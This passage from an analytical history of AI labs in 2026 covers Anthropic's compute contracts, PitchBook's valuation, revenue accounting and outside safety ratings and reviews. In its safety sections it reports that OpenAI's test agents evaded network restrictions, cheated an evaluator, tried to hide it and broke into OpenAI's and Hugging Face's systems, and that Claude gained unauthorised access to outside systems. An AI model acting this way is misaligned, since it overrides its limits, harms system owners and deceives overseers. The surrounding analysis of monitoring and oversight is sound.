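The comparison is imperfect because the labs count revenue differently and Anthropic's filing includes more kinds of obligation than AIStockWire's count. AIStockWire puts Anthropic's contracts at $671.5 billion, slightly below OpenAI's. Even so, OpenAI was clearly buying much further ahead in 2025, and a year later the difference had nearly disappeared.

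In 2025, OpenAI had good reasons to expect demand, because its revenue had more than tripled in a year and it was already short of chips. The plan's weakness was that it depended on investors and lenders supplying money for years. Friar's remark showed that OpenAI knew this at the time. Signing some large contracts was reasonable, but presenting $1.4 trillion as a commitment was not, because much of it had no firm price and OpenAI had no clear way to pay for it. The decision shouldn't be faulted because OpenAI missed its revenue target a year later, in late 2026, or credited because the industry ran short of chips, especially since many of the customers who caused that shortage were Anthropic's.

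Anthropic's caution in 2025 was also reasonable for a company with a $9 billion run-rate and no wealthy parent company. But the demand that overwhelmed it was plausible beforehand, because its run-rate had grown about ninefold in 2025 and another year like that would have taken it to about $80 billion. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs. A lab that plans for the 10th percentile should expect repeated shortages, so they don't prove that its forecasts were bad. They do suggest that it should have tried earlier to get contracts it could cancel, like the SpaceX lease, even at a higher price. It's unclear whether anyone was offering them in 2025.

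The commitments Anthropic made in 2026 look much less cautious. The company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay the first year's bill of $70.7 billion even without money from its listing, but it needs a lot of growth to pay for the later years. About $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. To keep compute spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its recent pace. As of June, its customers had committed by contract to buy only about $10.8 billion of services, according to Kahn.

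Anthropic's sales grew 47% in a single quarter, so $183 billion a year is a plausible target, and a shortage of computing power had just hurt the company. The 20-year power contracts are harder to justify because Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and must cover fuel costs without a cap. The company had struggled to forecast demand one year ahead, and these contracts will outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic may be able to resell the electricity, which should be easier than reselling five-year-old chips, but only if the other labs haven't also bought too much.

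## PitchBook's valuation of Anthropic, checked against the prospectus

Anthropic's revenue must keep growing very fast for the company to pay for the compute it has ordered and for its shares to be worth their price. On 9 June 2026, eight days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, PitchBook published a score for the company, a valuation, and a list of results that would change its view. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. PitchBook's analyst, Harrison Rolfes, had no audited accounts, so he estimated most of the figures. Anthropic's filings that autumn supplied many of the actual figures.

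### Five marks out of ten

PitchBook's AI Business Quality framework gives a company five marks and takes a weighted average:

| Dimension | What it rewards | Weight | Anthropic's mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | Large business customers who stay and spend more | 25% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Capital efficiency | High revenue for the money raised | 20% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Governance optionality | A simple structure with clear rights for investors | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
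| Moat durability | Advantages that rivals can't quickly copy | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Compute independence | Secure computing capacity at a known price | 15% | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 100% | | 8.2 |

PitchBook warned that the governance mark could fall as low as 5.5 once the prospectus showed who controlled the company. That would cut governance's contribution to the total from 1.6 to 1.1 and lower the total only to 7.7. Even a governance mark of 1, the lowest possible, would leave Anthropic at 6.8, far above OpenAI's 4.8. In any weighted average, good marks can make up for a problem that might be fatal by itself. OpenAI's investors considered writing their shares down to zero in November 2023 because of a governance crisis, and higher revenue wouldn't have reassured them.

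Anthropic had scored 7.4 in March, when Rolfes introduced the framework. More than half of the rise came from compute independence, which went from 5 to 8 after SpaceX's prospectus confirmed that it was renting chips to Anthropic. The lease gave Anthropic a predictable price, but it's odd to count it as independence when SpaceX is a competitor and can end the deal on 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

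### Dollars per quality point

PitchBook also divided each company's valuation by its score. It covered three AI labs that appear elsewhere in this history, as well as Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, and Safe Superintelligence, the research lab Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

| Company | Score | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation per point | Valuation ÷ revenue |
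|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 8.9 | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | $15.1 billion | 24.8 |
| Anthropic | 8.2 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $117.7 billion | 20.5 |
| xAI | 5.0 | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | $50 billion | 78.1 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | $177.5 billion | 26–34 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.3 | $32 billion | None | $13.9 billion | – |

PitchBook compared Anthropic's valuation of $117.7 billion per point with OpenAI's $177.5 billion and concluded, "One of these is mispriced." That doesn't follow, because a company's value depends on its size as well as its quality, and the score leaves size out. An excellent bakery could score 9 and be worth $1 million. Databricks looks nearly eight times cheaper than Anthropic per point, but investors were paying more for each dollar of Databricks' revenue than for each dollar of Anthropic's.

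The scale is also arbitrary, so the difference in price per point can change even if neither company does. OpenAI costs 51% more per point than Anthropic on PitchBook's scale. If the scale started at 0 instead of 1, so that every score dropped by a point, the difference would be 67%. If it ran from 11 to 20, the difference would be 9%.

In March Rolfes wrote that the scores "correlate inversely with valuation", meaning that investors paid more for companies with lower scores. For the five companies in that report, the correlation is about 0.02, which is practically zero. Dividing a company's valuation by its score adds nothing, but the scores are still useful as a checklist of what to examine, and PitchBook gave its reasons for each one.

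### Working backwards from $965 billion

The valuation is more informative. Instead of forecasting Anthropic's profits, PitchBook asked how much free cash flow the company would need in 2030 to justify its price. The standard formula is:

value today = [2030 free cash flow × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g)] ÷ (1 + r)⁴

Here r is the annual return investors require, which PitchBook set at 12%, and g is the growth rate after 2030, which it set at 3%. The part in square brackets is the value in 2030 of all the cash that comes later. Dividing by 1.12 four times converts it to a value in 2026. Each dollar of free cash flow in 2030 is then worth 1.03 ÷ 0.09 ÷ 1.574, or about $7.27 today. PitchBook didn't print this formula, but it reproduces the values in PitchBook's scenarios almost exactly:

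| Scenario | Gross margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Dividing the $965 billion valuation by 7.27 gives a required free cash flow of $133 billion in 2030. PitchBook's range was $120 billion to $135 billion, but $120 billion supports a valuation of only about $873 billion. PitchBook then assumed that Anthropic would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, and concluded that it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Using $133 billion narrows that range to about $380 billion to $440 billion. To reach it from $50 billion in four years, revenue would have to grow by 66% to 72% every year.

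PitchBook's base case was therefore 9% to 43% below what investors had just paid, yet it called itself "neutral" on the price. It explained that "neutral" didn't mean the price was fair, and that treating 2030 as the end of fast growth was conservative. The free cash flow needed to justify the price depends heavily on when growth slows and on the required return. If free cash flow grew by 20% a year until 2035 and then slowed to 3%, $68 billion in 2030 would be enough. If growth slowed after 2030, Anthropic would need $96 billion in 2030 at a required return of 10%, or $197 billion at 15%.

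Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above the June valuation. To justify that price under PitchBook's formula, Anthropic would need about $206 billion of free cash flow in 2030, and revenue of roughly $590 billion to $690 billion.

### Did PitchBook measure gross margin?

Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes told Morningstar that his "big focus" was gross margin, which should exclude the cost of training. PitchBook estimated gross margin from compute spending. Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected 56 cents for the second, so PitchBook put the margins at 29% and 44%.

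These estimates mixed training with inference. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Tully puts second-quarter spending at $5.6 billion. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, when revenue was about $4.7 billion, so Anthropic spent 71 cents per dollar of revenue, exactly PitchBook's figure. PitchBook must have used the same total, which Sacra points out doesn't establish a gross margin because it includes more than the cost of serving customers.

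The true margin was probably higher. For example, if 60% of the second quarter's compute went to serving customers, the gross margin would be 71% with compute as the only cost. Other direct costs, perhaps including the cut that resellers keep, would lower it.

PitchBook's two reports also defined gross margin differently. In March, Rolfes cited press reports that Anthropic's gross margin was about 40% in 2025. That figure can't have included training costs, because Anthropic's estimated compute costs that year were higher than its revenue. Someone comparing the two reports would think the margin fell from about 40% in 2025 to 29% in the first quarter, when the business was in fact becoming much more efficient.

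The confusion affects the valuation because a company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% can't easily turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow if it still has to pay for training. If the gross margin already includes training, the target is easier but still demanding. In the third quarter, Anthropic had 42% of its revenue left after all compute costs and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, so other costs were about 27% of revenue, excluding stock pay. If compute stayed at the same share of revenue, those other costs would have to fall to between 7% and 12% of revenue, before tax. Anthropic could manage that with revenue of $400 billion, but only if its other costs grew to no more than about 1.5 to 2.6 times their present size while revenue grew sixfold.

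### The predictions and the results

In June, PitchBook listed the results that would make it more or less positive about Anthropic. Listing them in advance made a bad result much harder to explain away.

| Test | More positive if | Less positive if | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Above 45% | Below 35% | No clear figure; after all compute, 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third |
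| Revenue from Amazon and Google | Below 15% of the total | Above 30% | Five largest customers, 25% together |
| Profit and cash | A profit under standard accounting rules in any quarter | No free cash flow until after 2029 | Operating profit in the second quarter but large net losses; free cash flow already positive |
| Run-rate revenue at the listing | Above $65 billion | Below $55 billion | About $68 billion, from third-quarter sales |
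| Control | Clean status as a public benefit corporation | Founders hold voting control | Both |

Anthropic met some conditions that would make PitchBook more positive and some that would make it less positive, and PitchBook hadn't said how it would combine them. Founder control was one of the negative conditions, and the founders got 50.1% of the general vote. But on PitchBook's scale, that would lower Anthropic's score by at most half a point.

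PitchBook was too cautious about revenue. It expected Anthropic to record $35 billion to $44 billion in 2026, but the company recorded $33.3 billion in the first nine months, and another quarter like the third would take the total past $50 billion. PitchBook may have underestimated how long the growth would last, but nobody had sold AI on this scale before, and a run-rate of $47 billion in May did not rule out a weak second half.

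The prospectus supports PitchBook's count of more than 1,000 companies that each paid over $1 million a year. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found 1,900 in the filing, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. But PitchBook gave revenue quality its highest mark, 9.2, partly because it thought contracts would keep business customers in place. Kahn reported that many of those customers could leave at any time, and Damodaran notes that Anthropic's claim about customer retention hasn't been fully tested. The score may accurately reflect how much customers like Claude, but it looks too high as a measure of guaranteed income.

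The evidence on sales through partners is less clear. PitchBook thought Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of revenue, and worried that some of this reflected the partners' own interests more than demand for Claude. If both are among the five customers that bring in 25% of revenue, their combined share is below PitchBook's danger level. If Anthropic instead counts the companies that buy through Amazon and Google as the customers, readers can infer little about the partners from the 25% figure.

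PitchBook's estimate of stock pay, $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter, was good. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.6 billion, and its unadjusted result was a loss of $567 million. Charges for matching employees' donations account for about $2 billion of the difference, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion, mostly stock pay.

The prospectus changed the assessment of capital efficiency, PitchBook's lowest mark, more than any other. PitchBook said that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion and that pessimists were entirely right on this point. But Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which suggests that it had used only about $10 billion, net of what it earned. It used so little partly because suppliers have paid for most of the hardware so far. Damodaran points out that very little of the compute investment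 that Anthropic's future depends on is in its accounts yet, and that the rest appears as commitments for later years. So Anthropic is more efficient than PitchBook thought, but less efficient than its bank balance suggests.

PitchBook had also said the third quarter would test whether the improvement in compute costs per dollar of revenue was lasting, because Anthropic would start paying SpaceX's full price. These costs rose from 48 cents in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, which by PitchBook's test meant the second quarter's improvement had been a matter of timing. But 58 cents is close to the 56 cents PitchBook had projected for the second quarter, so the result was disappointing only because the second quarter had gone unexpectedly well.

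### An $80.7 billion loss and a $693 million loss

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The operating result is sales minus compute, pay and other running costs. The net result also includes financing, and nearly all of the difference came from Anthropic's convertible notes.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into one share, worth $100 at the time. If the share price then rises to $250, the company owes the investor something worth $250, so it records a loss of $150 even though it has paid out no cash. This means the company reports a bigger loss the better it does. When the investor converts the note, the debt disappears and the investor owns a share. The other shareholders still bear a real cost, because they have in effect sold a share now worth $250 for $100.

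Even specialists can misread such accounts. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University well known for valuing companies, subtracted $72 billion for the conversion option and described the remaining $8 billion as an operating loss. The operating loss was $693 million, so nearly all of that $8 billion must have been other financing charges.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of the loss again came from the notes. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced sales by about $600 million.

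Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute. But without the $2 billion in donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, much the same as in the second quarter. The fall in its adjusted margin from 19% to 15% is better evidence that compute hurt the business, because that margin excludes both the donation charges and stock pay. But Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

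### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

PitchBook's table compared Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's as if the two companies counted it the same way. PitchBook did warn elsewhere in its note that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes the resellers' cut. OpenAI usually reports net revenue, which excludes it. Futurum Group expected the regulator and large investors to examine Anthropic's choice to report gross revenue closely.

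The difference became obvious that autumn. In September 2026 news reports put OpenAI's run-rate at $70 billion. In October Axios reported that it was $20 billion lower. According to its sources, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI hadn't lost any customers between the two reports. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the method decides which lab looks bigger:

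| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's usual method | $50 billion | $68 billion | Anthropic, by 36% |
| Both gross | $70 billion | $68 billion | OpenAI, by 3% |
| Both net | $50 billion | Not published | Anthropic, unless its partners keep at least $18 billion |

Net revenue is the fairer comparison, because a lab can't spend money that its reseller keeps. OpenAI's partners keep $20 billion of the $70 billion that customers pay, or 29%. Since OpenAI sells most ChatGPT subscriptions itself, the partners must keep a much larger share of the sales they handle.

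Anthropic would probably still lead OpenAI on net revenue. If partners handled 30% of Anthropic's sales, which is the top of PitchBook's range for Amazon and Google, those sales would come to about $20 billion a year. The partners would have to keep nearly 90% of that to bring Anthropic down to OpenAI's level. PitchBook suggested in June that Anthropic's "real" revenue might be $25 billion to $35 billion instead of $47 billion, but it reached that range by removing all sales connected with Amazon and Google, as well as the resellers' cut. Many of the companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider would presumably buy it directly if they had to.

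The method also affects which company looks more expensive. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, investors would pay 25 times its net revenue or 18 times its gross revenue. Anthropic's offer price was about 22 times its gross revenue, so OpenAI looks more expensive than Anthropic if it reports revenue net and cheaper if it reports revenue gross.

### Dissenters and analysts

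Some critics thought PitchBook's whole range was too generous. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility*, reported an analyst's estimate that Anthropic could be overvalued by as much as 93% at $2 trillion. If that means 93% of the price was excess, Anthropic would be worth about $140 billion, less than in PitchBook's bear case. The analyst also calculated the growth needed to justify the $2 trillion price and judged it nearly impossible.

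In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance academic Phalippou (2026) rejected the exercise itself. He argued that forecasts of distant cash flows may be reasonable for an electricity company but are hopeless for one whose main product barely existed a few years ago. He valued Anthropic at under $1 billion and offered no cash-flow model to support that figure. His criticism of the method is strong, since changing one assumption in PitchBook's formula can halve the answer. But working backwards from a price is less vulnerable than forecasting, because it only shows what a buyer has to believe. His own valuation also needs support, because the company held more than $100 billion in cash.

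Investors who bought at the listing mostly based their valuation on 2028 revenue. According to an article carried by Euronext, they applied a multiple to a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for that year. The growth path that PitchBook thought the June price required would lead to only $130 billion to $150 billion in 2028 revenue.

*Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’ as stock slips* (Chittum, 2026) gives Goldman Sachs' forecast of $136 billion for 2027, up from about $52 billion in 2026. Goldman helped sell the shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Even if the forecast is right, Anthropic would have to grow by 63% to 72% a year from 2027 to 2030 to justify the offer price by PitchBook's formula.

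Analysts were very positive in the first week of trading, even as the shares fell to $81.92 on 24 November, just below the offer price. Scott Berg of the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150, Canaccord Genuity $135 and Wedbush $120. Berg noted that Facebook's shares also traded below their offer price after its 2012 listing, then rose for three or four years. But Facebook is one of the most successful companies ever listed, so the comparison shows only that shares can recover from a bad start. Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm, was more worried about compute. He cited a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. PitchBook's formula uses a completely different method and gives a similar figure for the offer price.

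The research firm Hedgeye published opposing views of Anthropic's shares. 凤凰网's *同一机构两份相反报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, describes how Hedgeye analyst Felix Wang advised clients to bet against the shares, with a target of $59. Wang expected revenue of $120 billion in 2027, because investors were growing warier of financing data centres and competition would push prices down. His colleague Andrew Freedman publicly denied any part in that advice. Freedman saw a 15% to 20% chance that Anthropic would become for office work what Microsoft became for personal computers, but thought short-term investors might do better to wait until early shareholders could sell.

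Fifteen of the 17 analysts Bloomberg tracked recommended buying the shares. This is weaker support than it sounds, because analysts seldom recommend selling. By 1 December the shares were rising again, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that Baird had also rated them a buy, with a target 13% above the price at the time.

Wang's $59 a share would value Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, well above the top of PitchBook's base case in June. Much of the difference reflects revenue that PitchBook didn't expect so soon. But even the pessimist at Hedgeye assumed that Anthropic would more than double its sales in 2027. In late November, the company had been reporting results publicly for less than a month.

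## Safety ratings, forecasts and insider accounts

Anyone could check PitchBook's revenue forecast against Anthropic's accounts within months. Checking whether a lab manages dangerous models well is much harder, because good and bad safety decisions often have no visible result. Outsiders therefore grade the labs' written rules, review their risk assessments, look for patterns in their conduct and listen to their staff.

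### Marking the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores the frameworks of 12 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The study came from SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. The researchers adapted standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, divided into four groups that each count for a quarter of the total score. Within each group, the criteria they considered most important count for more.

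A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it covers the criterion sparsely and 75% if it covers it in detail with minor gaps. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its policy describes a similar post in detail. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median company scored 0%.

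| Lab | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

The median total was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational and accept that a young industry will fall short of it. A fairer benchmark than 100% is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision any of its peers had written for each criterion.

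Anthropic's one-point lead depends on how the four groups are weighted. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write its framework. Such help from the examiners would tend to raise G42's score even if they graded honestly.

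Labs get credit in the study for having a rule, whether or not the rule is good. A lab can score well for setting a danger threshold so high that no model will reach it in time. It can also score well for rules it then ignores. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs normally report them. A lab may also score too low because it never wrote down its careful habits.

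California now fines large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace is about that much every eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably hurt a lab more than the fine, but both give its lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in its framework.

### Seven experts and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI. For the July edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the overall grades and four of the domains for the same five labs:

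| Lab | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |

Existential safety covers a lab's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or destroying humanity. No company did well on it, and the panel called the attempts so far "entirely inadequate".

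Some panel members also lead groups that campaign about AI, so they may grade more harshly than other experts would. That would lower every lab's marks but have less effect on how the labs rank.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Anthropic nevertheless kept the C+ it had received the previous winter. Since the institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, outsiders can't tell whether the panel considered the broken promise unimportant or thought improvements elsewhere made up for it.

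### Where the ratings disagree

Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but well below it in the index. A one-point gap means little when the totals rest on hundreds of judgements. One reason for Meta's lead, though, is that its framework describes specific ways a disaster could happen, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

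The index also covers how companies behave. Its panel thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable as written, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Reviewers who read only the policy would give Meta credit for it without learning about the enforcement. The panel's grades for xAI show a similar gap, with a D for its written framework and an F for the company as a whole.

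Anthropic came first in both SaferAI's ratings and the index, but its own rules were different each time. SaferAI rated a May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still included the promise to pause. The index came out after Anthropic had removed that promise. SaferAI's 34% is therefore not a rating of the policy Anthropic follows now.

Investors can judge governance by different standards from safety reviewers. PitchBook rewards clear shareholder rights, and its overall scores put xAI slightly above OpenAI, while both safety ratings put OpenAI higher. An investor may see a trust that can dismiss directors without asking shareholders as a liability, even if a safety reviewer sees it as a safeguard.

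All these ratings reflect only the evidence available when they were compiled. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI ran a broad range of tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that during those tests, between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

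The panel could hardly have known about this, since OpenAI didn't know either. Still, running many tests is good evidence of careful management only if the lab can also contain the models it is testing. After OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

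### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen material that the graders have not. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of its models' dangers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that assessment, notes that the company had raised its rating of the danger from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

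Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on four claims. Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is "very unlikely". If some of these claims are wrong, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the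 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An invented calculation shows why the reasons matter when both sides agree on the answer. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, to be able to act on them, and to get past the safeguards:

| | Harmful aims | Able to act | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's view of today's model | 2% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0002% |
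| Reviewer's view of today's model | 30% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.015% |
| Lab's view of a much stronger model | 2% | 20% | 10% | 0.04% |
| Reviewer's view of a much stronger model | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% |

METR and Anthropic might both call today's risk low, but METR's reason for saying so stops applying as models improve, and Anthropic is working to improve them. An investor or regulator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

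Some evidence already supported METR's doubts about safeguards. The same security blog reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company had failed to notice for eleven months. A safeguard that can fail unnoticed for that long is a poor basis for confidence, though Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had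 revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

### More access, less published evidence

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR saw much more material for the November work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

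Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust much of METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

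People disagree about how far outsiders should trust METR. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the labs, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses these ties and the fact that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

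The first and last of these objections are the strongest. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR can only publish its findings and cannot give orders. There is less support in METR's reviews for the charge that it is too friendly, since it twice told Anthropic that the company's reasoning was inadequate, once under a contract that let Anthropic suppress the review. But outsiders might never have learned of a suppressed review, so the published ones could make METR seem freer to speak than it is.

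Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because even a fully independent auditor would have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. Accountants who disagree about whether to report gross or net revenue can still show readers how to convert one into the other, but safety evaluators have no comparable way to reconcile their judgments yet. This is a strong reason to publish their evidence, so that other people can interpret it differently.

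### Two lists of what Anthropic did

Outsiders can also judge a lab by what it does rather than what it writes about itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its stated fears. They included its enormous compute deals, its heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and its retreat from its promise to pause. The list also included a letter to Congress that blamed a faulty setup, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers' systems. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

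Amodei replied with his own list, which included support for California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, strong safeguards against biological weapons, the delay to Mythos, the fight with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He described Calvin's first four items as ordinary business and defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and two other matters better.

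Each man chose his own examples, so the length of the lists proves nothing. A more useful test of each item is whether a lab that cared only about profit would have done the same. Such a lab would certainly have bought the compute. But so would a lab that sincerely believed it had to stay at the frontier to influence others, which is Amodei's stated strategy, so we can't infer the motive from the purchases. Refusing Chinese customers is better evidence of conviction because it costs money. Mowshowitz accepts that many of these choices were expensive but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

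The letter to Congress is the most damaging item on Calvin's list, because Anthropic could have stayed at the frontier without playing down an accident. A rating of safety frameworks also can't capture this kind of evidence.

### A forecast that time won't settle

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger was thinking of future systems and considered the current ones low-risk, so his views are consistent with the "low" rating in Anthropic's risk report.

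We can eventually check a business forecast, such as whether Anthropic will list by the end of October, but there is no useful way to check Hubinger's. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Someone who initially thought Hubinger's estimate and no risk at all were equally likely would still give his estimate a 49.7% chance of being right after one safe year, and about 47% after ten.

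By the same arithmetic, a year without a catastrophe hardly supports a lab's own assurances, such as Anthropic's claim that its risk is low. Near misses, such as the break-ins that OpenAI found in July, are better evidence, as is how quickly a lab notices them.

### People who leave, and people who have to

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after training models there and at OpenAI. He accused the labs of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Asked on television whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei said that Coxon had not mainly been talking about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected this account almost immediately. The article is hostile to Anthropic, but Coxon is the best authority on what he meant.

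David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals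 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

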